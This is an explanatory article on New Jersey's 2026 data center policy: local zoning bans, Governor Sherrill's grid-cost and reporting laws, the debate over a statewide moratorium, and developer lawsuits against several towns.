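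Bans also had public support. In a Stockton University poll that NJ Spotlight News cites, 56% of registered voters said they would support a ban in their own town, and only 8% said data centers benefited their communities. In a town with no developer and no promised tax revenue, council members had almost nothing to gain by voting against a ban.

### Sherrill's four-point plan

Sherrill announced her plan on May 27, the day before Andover adopted its ban. According to the governor's office, it had four parts:

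- Data centers would pay for the grid infrastructure they need and bring new clean energy online.
- They would report their energy and water use.
- The state would set standards for community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises a town investments and limits on problems such as noise.
- Developers would use local building trades and pay prevailing wages.

#### The July law on grid costs

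The first part became the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026) (S731 in the Senate). Sherrill signed it on July 7 as the Data Center Fair Share Act, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) at Rutgers University. The act requires a separate class of electric rates for large data centers.

Earlier versions of the bill applied only to data centers of 100 megawatts or more. On May 28 the Senate rewrote it so that the Board of Public Utilities, which regulates electric companies, will choose a threshold of no more than 50 megawatts. The Board must also count neighboring or jointly owned facilities together, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting one campus into several smaller ones.

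A large data center will have to guarantee payment for at least 85% of the electricity supply it requests, normally for ten years. A developer that requests 300 megawatts, for example, must pay for at least 255 even if its data center uses less. It must also post a deposit or other security. These terms protect other customers if a utility builds a substation for a data center that later shrinks or closes. In a grid emergency, utilities must cut power to large data centers, except for designated critical equipment, before they cut it to homes.

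Assembly No. 796 directs the Board to "incentivize" data centers to bring their own clean energy, partly by giving connection priority to those that make binding commitments. The governor's office later described the July legislation as requiring data centers to do so, which is stronger than the bill's wording.

The law also does not address wholesale capacity prices, the largest known cause of the recent increase in bills. It expressly preserves federal authority over wholesale sales of capacity, so a data center in New Jersey will pay for its own substation, but its demand can still raise the price in PJM's capacity auction. The law does require large data centers to pay a proportionate share if PJM holds a special "backstop" auction to secure more supply.

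The law's new rates may not apply before 2028, because the Board has until July 2027 to write its standards and utilities then have 180 days to propose rates. Developers gain little by rushing to apply, since applications still pending when the rates take effect will generally be subject to them. But data center service that a utility approved before the law took effect is exempt from the 85% guarantee and the deposit.

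The New Jersey Business & Industry Association opposed the law. Its president, Michele Siekerka, said that "a tariff on an emerging industry is not the answer" and questioned whether data centers were the major driver of higher rates. The market monitor's estimates suggest that data centers were the major driver of the June 2025 increase.

#### The August measures

On August 27 Sherrill signed a second law, S3379/A4096, and said she had delivered on all four parts of the plan. The law requires data centers to report to the Board twice a year on matters such as total energy use, peak daily water use and backup power. The governor's office also announced guidance for towns on negotiating community benefits agreements.

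The guidance only partly delivered the last two parts. It advises towns on what to ask for and outlines the state's labor standards, but it does not require developers to agree to anything. It is also aimed at towns that want a data center, though a town with a ban could still use it. The town could keep its general ban and adopt a redevelopment plan for one site after a developer has signed an agreement. That might give the town more leverage than if data centers were already permitted.

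Sherrill also ended the state's tax credits for data centers. Hayes puts the canceled credits at $250 million, while *Sherrill: 'Towns can make their own decision' on data centers* (Debra Kahn, 2026) describes a $500 million program. Both figures could be right if the state had already committed half the money.

### The debate over a statewide moratorium

Two weeks before Sherrill announced her plan, more than 60 environmental, labor and community groups asked her to halt new data centers that use at least 20 megawatts until the state had stronger rules, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey Groups Seek Moratorium on New Data Centers*. ANJEC and the Pinelands Alliance want a three-year pause.

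Their main complaint is that the governor's approach comes too late to prevent harm. Jaclyn Rhoads, who directs the Pinelands Alliance, said that operators would report their water use only "AFTER the damage is done", with no stated consequence if a community's supply ran critically low. This is a fair criticism of the reporting law, because a report can show that a data center is using too much water, but someone else then has to act on it.

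In June, Red Bank became the first municipality to call for a statewide pause, according to Insider NJ's *Red Bank Bans Data Centers*. The town's deputy mayor, Kate Triggiano, said the issue "doesn't stop at our borders". Jersey City council members said that towns should not have to fight these projects one at a time. At least 440 New Jersey municipalities were not on ANJEC's October list of bans and restrictions, so a developer that one town refuses can still try many others.

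Sherrill answered on Politico's energy podcast that "there are other towns where it probably makes sense." Kenilworth's vacant Merck campus is the obvious example. Her spokesman, Darwin Pham, said that she had acted instead of spending three years on a study, and that the Sierra Club and New Jersey Citizen Action had backed her legislative approach. Environmentalists were divided. Some praised the reporting law, according to Knapp's *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more* (2026), while dozens of people protested outside the library where she signed it, according to Food & Water Watch's *Concerned Residents and Advocates Confront Sherrill, Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

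Some officials who banned data centers in their own towns opposed a statewide pause. Pollak said it "might be aggressive" and did not want to stop a community that found a data center useful. But Daniel Croson, a Republican committee member in Warren Township, said anything less than a full moratorium was not enough.

#### New York's one-year pause

New Jersey is usually compared with New York, where the legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order in July that also lasts a year but starts at 50 megawatts, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but its governor vetoed it,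 so New York's was the first statewide pause to take effect.

The New York legislature's bill would also create new electric and water rates for data centers and require public hearings. In early December, it had not yet reached Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*). New Jersey has already enacted one of these measures, a separate electric rate class.

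Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave Hayes the best argument against copying New York. New York runs its own regional grid, so a statewide pause can hold down demand across the whole system. In New Jersey, he said, most of the pressure on prices comes from other states. He is very likely right, and campaigners who promise that a New Jersey moratorium will lower bills are overstating its effect.

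The argument about noise, water and exhaust is stronger, because those effects stay near the site. The proposed size limits would not cover some of the projects that angered residents. If American Tower's building in East Greenwich drew 5 megawatts per 10,000 square feet, the density at which ANJEC calls a data center "hyperscale", it would need about 8.5 megawatts. Neither New York's order nor the 20-megawatt pause that New Jersey groups requested would stop a project of that size, but a local ban could.

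A New Jersey bill introduced in September, A5482, would pause data centers above 10 megawatts for six months. If lawmakers passed it in early 2027, the pause would end at about the time the Board must finish its standards under the July law. The bill is much more modest than a three-year moratorium, and it would give the Board time to finish before more large projects win approval.

#### State bills and local bans

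The Legislature could override local bans or protect them from lawsuits, but the best-known bills would do neither. The state Senate passed S-4304, which would prohibit nondisclosure agreements that keep data center plans from the public, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). Another bill, S680, would require new AI data centers to use renewable or newly built nuclear power, the New Jersey State Policy Lab reported in April. Sherrill prefers to let towns decide, which suggests she would be reluctant to sign a bill that overrode their bans.

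### Whether local bans are wise or lawful

Mayor Stephen Steglik of Mount Laurel thinks towns should not pass these bans. At a council meeting on November 16, after nearly a dozen residents raised concerns about data centers, he called other towns' bans "theater". He later wrote to Hayes that municipalities "technically cannot ban specific types of industry" and that it would be irresponsible to pass an ordinance knowing it would lead to a lawsuit.

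"Theater" reasonably describes some bans. Moor said Asbury Park's decision was "easy" because the city covers 1.4 square miles and has nowhere to put a data center. The word doesn't fit Monroe's ban, which blocked a project on land where the owner wanted to build.

Steglik's legal claim is too strong. Towns routinely use zoning to exclude kinds of industry, and Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall, considers the data center bans legally sound. But no New Jersey court is known to have decided whether a council acted reasonably in banning data centers.

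Hayes also found that Steglik and his running mate had received $6,500, about an eighth of what they raised, from Pennoni Associates, an engineering firm that works on data centers in other states. Steglik said that no engineering firm, including Pennoni, had approached the township about a data center and that the contributions complied with state law. Pennoni also gave to other New Jersey politicians, including Sherrill, and State Senator Troy Singleton pointed out that the firm does many other kinds of engineering. The contributions are weak evidence of why Steglik opposes a ban, though residents may reasonably dislike them.

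#### Which towns developers have sued

Dziobek disputes that bans invite lawsuits. He told Hayes that developers have sued New Jersey towns only over bans passed after a developer had proposed a project. He advises towns to "ban a data center now before a proposal comes".

Developers are known to have sued Monroe, Andover and Montgomery over their bans. Hayes left Andover out of his December article, perhaps by oversight or because that case had ended. Monroe fits Dziobek's claim well, since Hexa had land, a redevelopment plan that permitted data centers and an application. Andover fits it only loosely, because National Land Developers had discussed a data center with the township but never applied to build one.

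Montgomery is the hardest case for him. E. Kahn Development is seeking $300 million, the same amount Hexa seeks for each of its claims. According to Hayes, the township was still considering the company's application for a facility there when it adopted the ban. But a local report from early May, *Developer Submits Industrial Plan for Kenvue Campus* (Preston, 2026), says the company had filed an industrial plan for the site, a former Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue campus. *A New Jersey Town Draws a Line Against the AI Boom* (Preston, 2026) calls the ban "a preemptive strike".

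The company saw a data center as a possibility by June 18, when the township committee unanimously adopted the ban. Its lawyer, Craig Gianetti, told the committee that the site already had two 69,000-volt transmission lines and that strict standards would be better than a ban. The company sued, but if the pending plan did not include a data center, Montgomery adopted the ban before anyone had formally proposed one.

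The company may have trouble proving that it lost $300 million. Preston said the existing zoning allowed offices, farms, research labs and light manufacturing, but she did not mention data centers, so the company would first have to show that it could have built one there without the ban. It could also still pursue its industrial plan or the mixed-use housing it preferred.

The company's dispute with the township began before the ban. Preston reported that in January the company sued the planning board for refusing to hear a redevelopment plan, after the township withdrew the site from its affordable housing plan. The developer, Eli Kahn, said he had spent about $500,000 on a housing proposal at the township's request. He might not have sued over data centers if the township had let him build homes.

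Dziobek's claim therefore holds only in a looser form. Developers have sued where they already had an interest in a particular site, whether or not they had applied to build a data center there. Only three lawsuits have challenged the more than 120 bans and restrictions, and no town that acted without an interested developer is known to have been sued. Such a town is also safer from later lawsuits, because a developer that arrives a year after the vote will have missed the usual 45-day deadline to challenge it.

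East Greenwich approved its ban while American Tower's application was pending, but no lawsuit over the ban is publicly known. If the application was complete, the old zoning would generally still apply to it, so the company may have nothing to gain from challenging the ban.

Cities in other states have also faced the question of whether new restrictions apply to projects already proposed. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that planning commissioners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data center on November 12 because the developers had applied before the city changed its zoning. That same day, Prologis sued the city of Trenton, Ohio, where voters had just prohibited data centers above 25 megawatts. The company had approval for a 250-megawatt project and said it had already invested more than $42 million. Its claim to an exemption looks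 much stronger than those of the New Jersey developers because it had already started building.

#### The planning behind a ban

Beth McManus, a land-use planner who has worked with towns across New Jersey, is less concerned with timing. She told Hayes that adopting a ban does not automatically expose a town to a lawsuit. But a council that has not analyzed why data centers are wrong for its community risks "potentially losing that litigation", she said.

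Jersey City offers an example of such an analysis. In 2000, its master plan called for a review of data centers, and a 2020 update recommended removing them from the permitted uses in industrial zones. The planning board voted 6-0 to endorse the ordinance seven weeks before the council's final vote. This record would make it very hard for a developer to argue that the city acted simply out of panic about AI.

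Cherry Hill took a quicker approach. Its planner, Christopher Dochney, tied the ban to goals already in the master plan, such as creating jobs and "maintaining Cherry Hill as a garden suburb," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cherry Hill joins a growing list of South Jersey municipalities*. Those goals are general enough to justify many decisions, but they give a judge a reason specific to the town.

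McManus's and Dziobek's advice is compatible, since a town can study the question and still act before a developer arrives. But the copying Dziobek describes makes it easy to skip the study.

Assemblyman Balvir Singh, who represents Mount Laurel, wants towns to review their zoning openly and "set the rules of the game beforehand", whether they permit or restrict data centers. Steglik says nobody has applied to build one in Mount Laurel. If that remains true, the township can still commission a study before it votes, without a developer already waiting as there was in Monroe and Andover.
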